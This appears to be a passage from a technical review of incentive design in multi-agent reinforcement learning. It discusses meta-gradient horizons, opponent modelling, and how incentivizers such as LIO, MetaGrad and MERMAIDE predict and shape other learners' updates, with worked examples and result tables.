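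A designer that looks one update ahead would be prone to this mistake, since redistribution works immediately and discouragement takes many updates. But Yang and colleagues don't attribute it to $M = 1$, and they tried no other value. Welfare under the ordinary designer also peaked temporarily, near episode 25,000. MetaGrad's gradient, as written in the paper, accounts for taxes only through their effect on the agents' learning and has no term for the direct effect of redistribution on equality, so it isn't obvious how the designer found the shortcut.

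The same problem is well documented in research on training neural networks. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied programs that tune a network's learning rate by differentiating through a few training steps. A small learning rate lowers the error straight away by reducing random jitter in the weights, but it also slows progress in directions where the error changes only gradually. The harm from this slowdown appears much later, so a calculation that covers only a few steps includes the benefit but not the harm. Even when the calculation covered 100 steps, the resulting learning rates were too small by several orders of magnitude. Wu and colleagues called this *short-horizon bias*.

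However, Wu and colleagues also proved that looking one step ahead is optimal in simple cases, such as a noisy problem with only one direction to learn in. The prisoner's dilemma proof for LIO works for a related reason. When giving incentives carries no charge, a larger reward for cooperating pushes the recipient towards cooperation in every update, so the first update already points in the right direction.

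### What a longer horizon has to count

The lever example shows that a larger $M$ doesn't automatically correct how LIO weighs costs against benefits. Suppose A2 learns slowly, with a step size of 0.1, the case where A1 lowers its offer at full cost. A1 holds the incentive at 0.5 for $M$ updates, pays it in each of the $M$ episodes, and differentiates through all $M$ updates.

| Updates | Gain in the episode after the last update | Gain in all the episodes after updates | Cost of the incentives |
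|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 4.7 | 3.8 |

All figures are per unit of incentive and use A2's average update. MetaGrad measures the return only after the last update. By that measure, twenty updates look no better than one, because the gain and the cost both grow roughly in proportion to the number of updates.

If A1 counts its return after every update, the gain exceeds the cost with 16 or more updates. An incentive paid in the first episode still makes A2 more likely to pull the lever in the twentieth, and A1 now counts the returns from all the episodes in between. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) uses this kind of objective for single agents, adding up the values of all the policies in a sequence of updates. When incentives have a real cost, the choice of objective matters as much as the number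 of updates.

### Variance and memory

A longer chain also makes the gradient noisier. Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *One Step at a Time*, measured this with an agent that played the game Snake while tuning four settings of its own learning rule, including its discount factor. They varied how many updates the agent looked ahead and ran each version three times:

| Updates ahead | Final return | Spread of the meta-gradient (one update = 1) |
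|---|---|---|
| None (fixed settings) | 67 | – |
| 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |
| 1 to 3, averaged | 115 | 1.7 |
| 1 to 5, averaged | 113 | 2.6 |

Looking three updates ahead worked better than looking one ahead, but looking ten ahead did not, seemingly because the gradient estimates were too noisy. When Bonnet and colleagues reduced the noise in a much simpler problem by averaging 256 estimates of each gradient, a longer horizon gave faster learning and better results. Their remedy, shown in the last two rows, is a weighted average of the gradients for each horizon, with more weight on the short ones. This kept the benefit of looking three updates ahead with much less noise. The results for looking one update ahead varied a lot between the three runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

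This procedure would be harder for an incentivizer. The Snake agent is updating its own policy, so it can make several trial updates, play episodes with the resulting policies, and then discard every update except the first. A1 can't make A2 learn for ten updates and then undo them. It would have to simulate A2, or keep its incentives fixed during ten real updates and adjust them only a tenth as often. *IQ-Flow* uses simulation, differentiating through several simulated updates of the designer's own value estimates while the real agents learn by private rules.

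Part of the noise comes from the product of matrices in the formula for $\nabla_\eta \theta_M$. Fifty matrices that each stretch a change by 10% magnify it 117 times, while fifty that each shrink it by 10% leave only half a percent of it. The second derivatives in those matrices are also hard to estimate from sampled episodes. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves upper bounds on the resulting errors and finds that inaccurate second derivatives can greatly increase the bias when there are several updates.

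Memory also limits how far ahead the calculation can look. To apply the chain rule backwards, a program normally stores the intermediate results of every update, so memory use grows in proportion to $M$. The usual solution is to apply the chain rule through only a few updates, which brings back the short-horizon bias.

Even differentiating through the complete chain of updates may not help much. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) reports tests that tuned training settings by differentiating through whole training runs, shortened to between 200 and 1,000 updates. Results improved substantially on small datasets, but hardly at all on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. The paper suggests that on harder problems the tuning gets stuck in solutions of similar quality, regardless of how many updates it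 differentiates through.

None of these experiments involved paying another agent. Their results suggest trying to look ahead perhaps three updates before trying thirty, but the best number for an incentivizer will depend on how noisy its recipients' learning is and how long its incentives take to have their full effect.

### Skipping to the end of learning

If the recipient finishes learning before the incentives change, the incentivizer doesn't need the chain at all. A2's policy gradient is zero at its final policy $\theta_2^*$, and it has to be zero at the new final policy when $\eta$ changes slightly. Differentiating this condition gives

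$$\nabla_\eta \theta_2^* = -\left(\nabla^2_{\theta_2} V_2\right)^{-1} \nabla_\eta \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2,$$

where $V_2$ includes the incentives. This is *implicit differentiation*. It uses only the final policy, so memory doesn't grow with the number of updates. But it requires the inverse of a matrix that has a row and a column for every parameter of A2's policy.

Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this inverse, which they describe as computationally demanding and often impractical. Their algorithm adjusts the payments and the recipients' policies together, under the constraint that the recipients earn as much in total as they would from their best responses. It needs only first derivatives, and they prove that it converges to a stationary point. They assume that a recipient with several equally good policies picks the one that is best for the payer.

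Best responses also bring back the threshold that makes the Escape Room difficult. If the payment is below 1, A2's best response is never to pull the lever, so a slightly larger payment changes nothing and the derivative is zero. Many of these methods therefore assume that the recipient gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. With a bonus of weight $\tau$, A2 pulls the lever with probability $1/(1 + e^{(1-\eta)/\tau})$, which rises smoothly with the payment. At a payment of 0.5, A1 gains about 3.9 per unit of incentive if $\tau = 0.5$, but only 0.009 if $\tau = 0.05$. The gradient is therefore informative only if the recipient still chooses fairly randomly after it has finished learning.

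The same assumption makes the calculation simpler. *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a gradient that needs no inverse matrix, but the payer needs access to the recipient's policy and value estimates. The gradient favours changes that make the recipient place more value on actions that benefit the payer more than the recipient's average action does. LIO assigns credit to individual actions in much the same way.

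Following an exact gradient of this kind can still give poor results. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) studies leaders that influence a learner by changing its environment. Where rewards changed sharply, exact gradients sometimes became enormous and left the leader stuck in a poor solution. A version that had to estimate the learner's rewards and discarded the least reliable parts of its estimate avoided this problem.

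Yang and colleagues give a more general reason for not waiting until recipients finish learning. Only the final incentives have to work, so there is no obvious need to know the best response to every set tried along the way. This argument is good when early mistakes are easy to undo, but in the simulated economy, productivity took tens of thousands of episodes to recover.

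## What must the incentivizer know about the recipient, and can it work from an estimate?

An incentivizer needs information about the recipient's internals, whether it looks one update ahead or several. In most of the experiments so far, it could read the recipient's policy parameters directly because the same researchers had programmed both agents. It has no such access when it meets an agent that someone else programmed. Baumann and colleagues call their own version of this assumption of access restrictive, and point out that agents in adversarial settings can have a reason to hide their inner workings.

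### What the exact gradient needs

LIO's gradient shows what A1, the incentivizer, has to know about A2, the recipient:

$$\nabla_\eta J_1 = \beta \sum_t \left[ \nabla_{\theta_2'} J_1 \cdot \nabla_{\theta_2} \log \pi_{\theta_2}(a_{2,t} \mid o_{2,t}) \right] \nabla_\eta G_{2,t}$$

| What A1 needs to know | Where it enters |
|---|---|
| A2's network design and policy parameters | The gradients of $\log \pi$, at the old parameters and again at the new ones inside $\nabla_{\theta_2'} J_1$ |
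| A2's update rule | The form of the whole expression |
| A2's step size | The factor $\beta$ |
| A2's observations and actions | The arguments of $\pi$, in both episodes |
| A2's discount factor | $\nabla_\eta G_{2,t}$, where it sets the weight on later incentives |
| A2's extrinsic rewards | Only the position of the new parameters $\theta_2'$ |
| When A2 updates, and from which episodes | The steps included in the sum, and the start of the validation trajectory |
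| How an incentive changes A2's reward | $\nabla_\eta G_{2,t}$, where one unit of incentive counts as one unit of reward |

The last row lists the assumption that A2 learns from an incentive as it does from any other reward. If A2 gave incentives only half the weight of its other rewards, each unit of incentive would have half the benefit A1 calculates. In the Escape Room, an incentive for pulling the lever would then have to exceed 2, the most an LIO agent can give there.

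LIO ties each incentive to a single update of A2. This can be wrong if A2 stores old episodes and learns from them repeatedly, as many reinforcement-learning agents do, because an incentive then keeps affecting A2 long after A1 has changed its incentive function.

For a single update, A1 doesn't need to know A2's extrinsic rewards if it can read A2's new parameters, because the rewards affect only those parameters. If A1 must calculate the parameters itself, the error from ignoring the rewards can still be small. In the lever example with a step size of 1, leaving out A2's penalty for pulling changes the estimated gain from 0.244 to 0.268 per unit of incentive. With a step size of 0.1, the error is about 1%. The rewards matter more in a calculation that covers several updates, because the matrices that carry an effect from one update to the next depend on A2's full return.

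Extrinsic rewards also matter more when the incentive isn't simply added to them. In MetaGrad's simulated economy, each additional coin is worth less to an agent than the one before, so a tax's effect on an agent's reward depends on how many coins the agent already has. The MetaGrad designer's training gradient replicates the whole calculation from tax rates to each agent's reward, including the agent's utility function. Yang and colleagues write that the designer doesn't know these private utility functions, but that is true only of the observations from which it sets taxes.

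The three main methods need similar access:

| | Baumann and colleagues' planner | LIO | MetaGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients' policy parameters | Known | Known, or estimated in a decentralised version | Known |
| Assumed learning rule | Gradient ascent | Policy gradient or actor-critic | Policy gradient, actor-critic or PPO |
| Recipients' step sizes | Known | Known | Known |
| Recipients' next update | Predicted | Made before the incentives change | Made before the incentives change |
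| Suggested substitute for reading parameters | Maximum likelihood | Maximum likelihood | Behavioural cloning |
| Results with that substitute | None | Escape Room | None |

The incentivizer also needs to know an actor-critic recipient's value function, because the recipient's updates use this learned estimate of future reward. When Baumann tested the planner in the Coin game, the planner was given the exact value function that each learner was using.

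The calculation can restrict how researchers build the recipients. In the version of the economy with pre-trained agents, Yang and colleagues gave memory layers to the designer and the agents' value networks, but left them out of the agents' policies to avoid complications with second-order gradients.

Outside an experiment, an incentivizer can rarely choose the recipient's learning algorithm or its parameters. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) raises this objection to an earlier model of a principal who pays a learning agent to choose among options with uncertain rewards. An agent that was still learning could behave as that model assumed, but only if both parties adopted specific algorithms with specific parameters, which neither can usually force on the other.

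### Fitting a model to the recipient's behaviour

If A1 can't read A2's policy, it can estimate the policy from A2's behaviour. This is *opponent modelling*. At the end of each episode, decentralised LIO looks for the parameters that make A2's recorded actions most probable:

$$\hat\theta_2 = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_t \log \pi_{\theta}(a_{2,t} \mid o_{2,t}).$$

Statisticians call this a maximum-likelihood estimate. In machine learning, training a policy to reproduce recorded actions is also known as *behavioural cloning*. A1 then applies A2's learning rule to its estimate:

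$$\hat\theta_2' = \hat\theta_2 + \beta \sum_t \nabla_{\hat\theta_2} \log \pi_{\hat\theta_2}(a_{2,t} \mid o_{2,t}) \, G_{2,t}(\eta).$$

This is a *fictitious update*. A1 simulates it, while A2 makes its real update separately. The simulated parameters depend on A1's incentives through $G_{2,t}(\eta)$, so A1 can differentiate through them as before.

Decentralised LIO solved both Escape Room games this way, though more slowly than the version with direct access. Yang and colleagues don't investigate why it was slower.

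One likely cause is that a single episode has at most five steps, which is little data for estimating a policy. In the lever example, A2 makes only one choice, and if it doesn't pull, the maximum-likelihood estimate is that it never pulls. The sigmoid is flat at that extreme, so the gradient vanishes. A1 can avoid this by adjusting its previous estimate a little after each episode, which in effect averages over recent behaviour. Foerster and colleagues fitted their models this way. But A2 keeps learning during those episodes, so the estimate lags behind A2's current policy.

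Exploration also distorts the estimate. In the three-agent Escape Room, LIO needed agents to choose at random 30% of the time. An agent whose policy always picks the lever therefore goes there only 80% of the time, including random choices of the lever. A1 will underestimate how strongly that policy favors the lever unless its model of the agent includes the same exploration rule.

Baumann and colleagues proposed the same maximum-likelihood estimate two years before LIO, but they didn't test it, so their weaker results with sampled gradients don't show how much using the estimate would hurt performance. Baumann's 2022 thesis still lists opponent modelling as future work. Yang and colleagues say that behavioural cloning could remove MetaGrad's need for access. They didn't test this either, but cite LIO and LOLA as demonstrations of it.

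The LOLA result is less encouraging than the Escape Room result. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents in the Coin game, with ten runs of each version. Agents that could read each other's parameters picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, while agents that had to estimate the parameters did so about 60% of the time. Ordinary learners pick up coins indiscriminately, which would give 50%, so the agents that used estimates achieved only about a third of the improvement. Their training was also less stable and their returns were lower.

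LIO might lose less than this because it needs only first derivatives, whereas LOLA uses sampled second derivatives, which are noisy even when the policy is known. But a policy is easy to estimate in the Escape Room, where two agents with three possible positions each can be in only nine arrangements. In MetaGrad's economy, a single observation contains 1,225 numbers, and an agent has 44 actions for trading alone. A model fitted there would have to predict what an agent does in many situations that A1 has never seen it face.

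### What the estimate doesn't replace

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes opponent modelling as relaxing LIO's need to know other agents' parameters, but most other requirements remain. In the decentralised version, A1 still knows that A2 learns by policy gradient, needs a step size for the fictitious update, and sees A2's observations and individual rewards. All agents in each experiment had the same implementation, so A1's own network design was a correct model of A2's.

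Yang and colleagues defend the incentivizer's access to the recipient's observations and rewards by arguing that an agent needs this information to give incentives rationally. That seems too strong. To reward A2 for pulling a lever, A1 has to see A2 pull it, but it doesn't need to know what A2 could see at the time. A1 can also find a large enough reward by trying several, without knowing exactly what A2 loses by pulling.

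The distinction hardly matters in the Escape Room, where every agent sees everyone's position and the rules determine the rewards. But each LIO agent also observes the total incentives it has given others during the episode. In the three-agent game, A1 therefore can't reconstruct A2's observations without knowing what A2 has given the third agent.

If A1 can't observe A2's rewards, it might infer them from how A2's policy changes as it learns. *Inverse reinforcement learning* usually estimates a reward function from the behaviour of an expert that has already learned. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) instead estimates it from the sequence of policies an agent produces while learning. The method assumes that each change in policy follows the gradient of the learner's return, so each change is evidence of which behaviour the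 rewards favour. The paper also extends the method to cases where only the learner's behaviour is recorded, not its policies, and tests it in a grid world and in simulated robot control.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also uses recorded states and actions, and estimates the policy with a new form of behavioural cloning. According to the paper, the reward is difficult to recover without the learner's parameters at every step.

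Both methods assume that A2 is a gradient learner, so they can't correct for an incentivizer that assumes the wrong learning rule. If A2 learns in some other way, part of the resulting error will end up in the estimated rewards.

Passive observation also cannot separate a recipient's step size from the scale of its rewards. An agent with a step size of 0.1 and rewards of 10 makes the same policy-gradient updates as one with a step size of 1 and rewards of 1. An incentivizer can tell them apart by adding a known payment to the reward, which changes the update ten times as much for the agent with the larger step size.

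### How errors reach the incentives

#### The wrong step size

For small updates, A1's estimate of an incentive's benefit is proportional to the step size it assumes for A2, but the cost doesn't depend on that step size. In the lever example, if A2's true step size is 0.1 and A1 assumes 1, A1 calculates a gain of 0.244 per unit of incentive when the correct figure is 0.025. The expected cost at full weight is 0.2, so A1 raises the incentive when it should lower it. If the true step size is 1 and A1 assumes 0.1, it makes the opposite error.

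A wrong step size therefore acts like a wrong cost coefficient, and tuning the coefficient can compensate for it. Overestimating the step size might even help when the recipient learns slowly, since a one-update calculation underweights benefits that build up over time.

If the cost coefficient is zero and there is only one recipient, an error in the estimated step size mainly changes how fast the incentives grow. With several recipients, A1 adds up the gradients for all of them. If it overestimates one recipient's step size and underestimates another's, the sum can point in a different direction than it would with the correct step sizes, because A1 uses the same incentive network for both.

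The choice of optimizer can also hide an error in the step size. In the Escape Room, LIO used separate copies of Adam for the benefit and the cost, so a consistently wrong step size would have had little effect on the balance between them. The experiment shows that A1 can work from an estimated policy, but it would be poor evidence about how precisely A1 has to know the step size.

#### The wrong policy

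An inaccurate estimate of A2's policy can change the gradient's direction as well as its size. LIO's surrogate loss pairs the probabilities from A2's updated policy with the actions and returns recorded in the validation trajectory. In the decentralised version, those probabilities come from A1's model of A2, but A2's real policy produces the actions.

Suppose A1 receives 30 when A2 pulls the lever and 20 when it doesn't. This is the lever example with 20 added to both outcomes, so pulling is still worth 10 to A1. A2's real probability of pulling after its update is 0.188, but A1's model puts it at 0.3. For a sigmoid policy, the gradient of the log-probability is $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$ when A2 pulls and $-0.3$ when it doesn't. The average that A1 calculates is

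$$0.188 \times 0.7 \times 30 \; - \; 0.812 \times 0.3 \times 20 \approx -0.9.$$

The correct value is about 1.5. A1 would calculate that it loses when A2 pulls the lever more often, so it would reduce the incentive for pulling.

The error comes from the added 20, whose contributions from pulling and not pulling cancel only when A1's model predicts the correct probability. In this one-step game, A1 can remove the error by subtracting its average return from each recorded return, which brings the result back to 1.5 whatever its model predicts. Policy-gradient methods often subtract an average to reduce noise, but LIO's published loss uses the plain return. In longer games, A1 would have to estimate a separate average for each situation.

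#### The wrong parameters behind the right behaviour

Even a model that predicts A2's actions perfectly can be wrong about how A2 learns, because networks with different weights can behave identically. Foerster and colleagues give the example of rearranging the units in a layer.

Rearranging the units is harmless because the network also learns in the same way, but other differences matter. Suppose A2's probability of pulling is a sigmoid of $3\theta$, while A1 models it as a sigmoid of $\theta$. Both can represent a probability of 0.2. But with the same small step size, A2's policy moves nine times as far as A1 predicts, because the factor of 3 enters once when A2 calculates its gradient and again when the new parameter changes its behaviour.

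With a single parameter, this mismatch is another step-size error. In a large network, it can differ from one situation to the next. A1 might correctly predict how a reward for clearing waste at one point on the river changes A2's behaviour there, but not how much it changes A2's behaviour at other points. More data about A2's current behaviour won't resolve this, because two networks can behave identically in every situation and still generalise differently from the next reward.

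*Learning to Model Opponent Learning* (2020) provides some experimental evidence that accuracy matters. Its agents defend a goal against an attacker, using predictions of the attacker's actions to choose their own moves. The paper compares trained models with an untrained model and a perfect predictor, and finds that performance is highly sensitive to accuracy. Modelling how the attacker learns also improved the predictions. However, an incentivizer has the harder task of predicting how a reward would change the other agent's next update.

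### When the recipient learns by a different rule

If A1 assumes the wrong update rule, it can predict the opposite of an incentive's actual effect, even if it knows everything else. For example, a *Q-learner* estimates the value of each action and prefers actions with higher estimates. In a one-step game, it moves its estimate for the action it just took part of the way towards the reward it received, and leaves its other estimates unchanged.

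Suppose A2 pulls the lever a fifth of the time. A1 considers changing a weight in its incentive network that would add 1 to the reward for pulling and 0.5 to the reward for not pulling. Side effects like this are common because a network uses many of the same weights for every action. Per unit of step size, the average effects on A2's next update are:

| A2's learning rule | Calculation | Effect on A2's preference for pulling |
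|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 0.2 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) | +0.08 |
| Q-learning | 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 | −0.2 |

A policy-gradient learner becomes more likely to pull, while a Q-learner becomes less likely to, because it takes the other action, and so updates that action's estimate, four times as often. If the rewards stayed in place, the Q-learner's estimates would eventually catch up and it would come to favour pulling more than before. But an incentivizer that looks one update ahead would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

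The calculation can accommodate Q-learners if A1 knows that it faces one. In an appendix to the MetaGrad paper, Yang and colleagues convert the recipient's estimated values $Q(o, a)$ into action probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{e^{\tau Q(o,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\tau Q(o,b)}},$$

where a larger $\tau$ makes A2 choose the action with the highest value more consistently. The designer then differentiates through the Q-learning update. They report no experiment with this version. It also assumes that A2's choices vary smoothly with its estimates. Many Q-learners instead take the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves. A slightly larger incentive then usually changes nothing about their behaviour, until one estimate overtakes another and the behaviour changes abruptly.

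*LOQA* makes a similar assumption. It has access to the opponent's real action values rather than its policy parameters, though the paper notes that an agent could use its own estimate of those values.

An unfamiliar optimizer can also make A2's response hard to predict. If A2 uses policy gradients with Adam, its first update has almost the same size however large the gradient is. In the lever example, incentives of 0.5 and 0.9 would reduce A2's probability of pulling by about the same amount, while an incentive of 1.1 would increase it. This brings back the threshold that LIO's gradient was supposed to smooth out. Later updates depend on Adam's running averages, so A1 would have to know or estimate those as well. LIO's Escape Room and Cleanup experiments avoid this problem because the recipients used plain gradient steps for their policies.

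There seems to be no published test of LIO or MetaGrad with a recipient whose learning rule differs from the one used in the incentivizer's calculation. Yang and colleagues did include a Q-learner in the LIO paper's asymmetric Escape Room, but they paired it with the baseline that learns on a slower timescale and doesn't model its recipient's learning.

The closest evidence comes from a round-robin tournament in which Foerster and colleagues had LOLA agents play several other kinds of learner, including two Q-learners and two agents that gradually shift their policies towards the action with the highest estimated value. One of those two, WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"), also changes its learning rate depending on whether it is winning. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 steps. LOLA had the highest average return in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies,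 a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

So a gradient-based model can be useful against learners it doesn't describe. The prisoner's dilemma is an easy test, though, because a policy that rewards cooperation and punishes defection gives almost any reward-seeking learner a reason to cooperate. The policies also had only five probabilities each, and LOLA used exact gradients. The average return doesn't measure how well LOLA predicted any particular opponent's updates.

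## Can an incentivizer learn to predict a learner it has not met?

When a recipient's learning rule is unknown, an incentivizer can train on many simulated learners and then apply what it has learned to a new one. *MERMAIDE* (Banerjee, Phade and colleagues, 2023) trains an incentivizer this way. The incentivizer observes a learner's actions, but not its rewards, parameters or update rule. Decentralised LIO instead estimates the recipient's policy by maximum likelihood and then applies a known update rule.

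### The task

The recipients are *bandit* learners, which choose among the same options, called arms, at every step. Each arm gives a noisy reward around a fixed average. A learner's choices don't change its situation, so it only has to find out which arm is best. In these experiments, the learner has ten arms with average rewards between 0 and 1, and it updates after each of 200 steps. The incentivizer's goal is to get the learner to choose one particular arm, which usually isn't the one with the highest average reward.

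At each step the incentivizer chooses an intervention of 0, 0.5 or 1. This amount is added to the reward for the preferred arm and subtracted from the reward for every other arm. The incentivizer's score for an episode is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{200} \left( \mathbf{1}[a_t = a^*] - \alpha c_t \right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a_t = a^*]$ is 1 if the learner chose the preferred arm and 0 otherwise, $c_t$ is the size of the intervention and $\alpha$ is the weight on its cost. The incentivizer has to commit to an intervention before it sees the learner's choice, and it pays the cost whatever the learner chooses. An LIO agent sees the action first.

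An intervention of 0.5 shifts the gap between the preferred arm and any other by 1, which is always enough to make the preferred arm the best at that step. The difficulty here is knowing when to intervene, whereas the main obstacle in the Escape Room was finding a large enough incentive.

The right time depends on how the learner explores. Banerjee and colleagues used two standard algorithms. A *UCB* learner (for "upper confidence bound") picks the arm with the highest value of

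$$\bar{r}_a + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is the arm's average reward so far and $n_a$ is the number of times the learner has tried it. The second term is a bonus for arms it has rarely tried, so a UCB learner explores mostly at the start, and explores more if $\beta$ is larger. An *epsilon-greedy* learner picks the arm with the best average so far, except that with probability $\epsilon$ it picks at random. It explores at the same rate throughout.

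Banerjee and colleagues compared two fixed intervention schedules with the same total cost on UCB learners. One intervened at every tenth step and the other at each of the first 20 steps. The early schedule worked better because it reached the learner while it was still exploring, but the effect didn't always last. In one case, the preferred arm had an average reward of 0.02 and the learner's own best arm had 0.93. When the interventions stopped, the learner discovered its best arm and stopped choosing the preferred one.

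### Prediction and practice instead of a derivative

MERMAIDE has two recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The first is a *world model* that predicts the learner's next action. Its parameters $\omega$ are chosen to maximise

$$\sum_{t} \log \hat\pi_\omega(a_t \mid a_{t-1}, x_{t-1}, h_{t-1}),$$

where $x_{t-1}$ is the previous intervention and $h_{t-1}$ is the network's memory. The same world model serves every learner, so it can tell learners apart only by what they have done so far in the episode. The second network chooses the intervention. Its inputs are the learner's last action, the last intervention and the action that the world model considers most likely next.

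The incentivizer learns by ordinary policy gradient from its score for the whole episode, without differentiating through the learner's update. The learner updates 200 times during that episode, so the score includes both what an early intervention subtracts and what it later adds. A give-reward agent in the Escape Room lacks this longer horizon. The horizon is practical here because bandit learners learn quickly and a simulator can restart them as often as necessary.

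The incentivizer also trains to adapt quickly. Banerjee and colleagues used MAML, an algorithm that looks for starting parameters from which a small amount of further learning works well. Let $J_i(\theta)$ be the incentivizer's expected score with learner $i$. With a single adaptation step, training alternates between

$$\theta_i = \theta + a \nabla_\theta J_i(\theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + b \, \nabla_\theta \sum_i J_i(\theta_i),$$

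where $a$ and $b$ are step sizes. The first formula adapts the incentivizer to one learner. The second improves the shared starting point, judged by how well the adapted versions do. This involves a meta-gradient, but it runs through the incentivizer's own update, whose parameters the incentivizer can read.

When the incentivizer meets a new learner, it plays one episode, updates its intervention network once while the world model stays fixed, and then plays a second episode, which is scored. The learner restarts from scratch for the second episode, which would be hard to arrange with a real recipient. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also report scores without adaptation, using the first episode.

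They first tested meta-training without a world model, in a game with a known answer. A learner gets $u$ for cooperating and $1-u$ for defecting, and an intervention adds 1 to the payoff for cooperating and subtracts 1 from the payoff for defecting. A learner that can't see the interventions and judges by average payoffs will cooperate if the incentivizer intervenes in more than $(1-2u)/2$ of the rounds. For $u = 0.3$, that is a fifth of the rounds. (The paper gives the fraction as $(2u+1)/2$, apparently a sign error, since a learner with $u$ just below 1/2 would then need an intervention in almost every round.) After meta-training, the incentivizer found the right strategy for new learners with one adaptation step. In the single-round version, it needed more training when it saw only a noisy measurement of $u$.

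### Learners that use a familiar algorithm

In the bandit experiments, the incentivizer trained on 15 learners and was scored on 10 others with different rewards. Banerjee and colleagues ran each method three times. The table shows scores for an incentivizer trained on UCB learners with $\beta = 0.17$ and another trained on epsilon-greedy learners with $\epsilon = 0.1$. All the learning methods adapted for one episode except where the table shows otherwise.

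| Method | UCB, β = 0.17 | UCB, β = 0.42 | UCB, β = 0.67 | Greedy, ε = 0.1 | Greedy, ε = 0.3 | Greedy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 8 | 12 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 119 | 98 | 77 | 115 | 54 | 22 |
| Meta-learning alone | 133 | 107 | 77 | 122 | 58 | 12 |
| World model alone | 123 | 100 | 75 | 115 | 70 | 38 |
| MERMAIDE, no adaptation | 148 | 120 | 89 | 133 | 86 | 37 |
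| MERMAIDE | 154 | 129 | 87 | 138 | 85 | 37 |
| Rule with perfect predictions | 173 | 154 | 126 | 156 | 105 | 62 |

The last row shows a benchmark that intervenes exactly when the learner is about to choose another arm, which no real incentivizer could know in advance.

Plain reinforcement learning raises the score from 3 to 119 on UCB learners with $\beta = 0.17$. The world model alone adds another 4 points and meta-learning alone adds 14, but together they add 35. Adapting to the individual learner contributes only 6 of those 35 points, so most of MERMAIDE's advantage is present from its first step with a new learner.

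Scores fall as learners explore more. Part of the fall is unavoidable, because an epsilon-greedy learner with $\epsilon = 0.5$ makes half its choices at random. With ten arms, it can choose the preferred one at most 55% of the time on average, or 110 times in 200 steps. The benchmark falls too, but MERMAIDE's score falls proportionally more, from 88% of the benchmark at $\epsilon = 0.1$ to 60% at $\epsilon = 0.5$.

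The world model helps most when the learners are erratic. When Banerjee and colleagues trained incentivizers on learners with $\epsilon = 0.5$, the versions without a world model learned to stop intervening because their interventions achieved too little to outweigh the penalty for making them. These versions scored about the same as no intervention. MERMAIDE scored 46 on new learners of the same kind.

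The scores come from only three runs, and another three gave MERMAIDE 144 instead of 154 at $\beta = 0.17$, still ahead of the 133 for meta-learning alone. The extra runs on epsilon-greedy learners do not help, because the paper lists a score of 133 at every level of exploration. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the highest possible average is 110, so at least some of those entries must be wrong.

### Learners that use another algorithm

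The experiments so far varied how much the learners explored, but not their algorithm. Banerjee and colleagues also trained on one algorithm, UCB or epsilon-greedy, and tested on the other without adaptation. They had chosen settings in advance so that both kinds of learner explored about equally often. With no intervention, UCB learners with $\beta = 0.42$ chose something other than their best arm about 70 times in 200 steps, and epsilon-greedy learners with $\epsilon = 0.3$ did so about 68 times.

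Transfer from epsilon-greedy to UCB worked well. The table compares it with transfer between UCB learners that explore by different amounts, also without adaptation.

| Incentivizer trained on | β = 0.17 | β = 0.27 | β = 0.42 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.3 | 138 | 102 | 116 | 96 | 77 |
| UCB, β = 0.17 | 148 | 138 | 120 | 103 | 89 |
| UCB, β = 0.67 | 115 | 114 | 103 | 100 | 89 |
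| No intervention | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

An incentivizer that had never trained on UCB learners did nearly as well as those that had, and in some cases better.

Transfer failed in the other direction. An incentivizer trained on UCB learners with $\beta = 0.42$ scored 103 on epsilon-greedy learners with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 67 on those with $\epsilon = 0.2$. As exploration increased further, its score fell to 30 and then to 8. Learners that explore this much choose the preferred arm 9 to 11 times without any intervention, so the incentivizer achieved nothing. It isn't clear from the score whether it had mostly stopped intervening or was losing points on interventions that didn't work.

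The benchmark with perfect predictions still scores between 62 and 87 on the two most exploratory settings, so a limit on what any incentivizer could achieve with such learners doesn't explain MERMAIDE's low scores. Meta-learning seems to have made the problem worse, since an incentivizer with a world model but no meta-learning scored 68 and 28 where MERMAIDE scored 30 and 8.

Banerjee and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to randomness. A UCB learner's exploration follows from its past rewards and action counts, so a network can learn to predict it. An epsilon-greedy learner explores at random, so its history can't be used to predict its next random choice. An incentivizer trained on epsilon-greedy learners has learned to work without reliable predictions and can still do so with a UCB learner, but one trained on UCB learners hasn't learned this.

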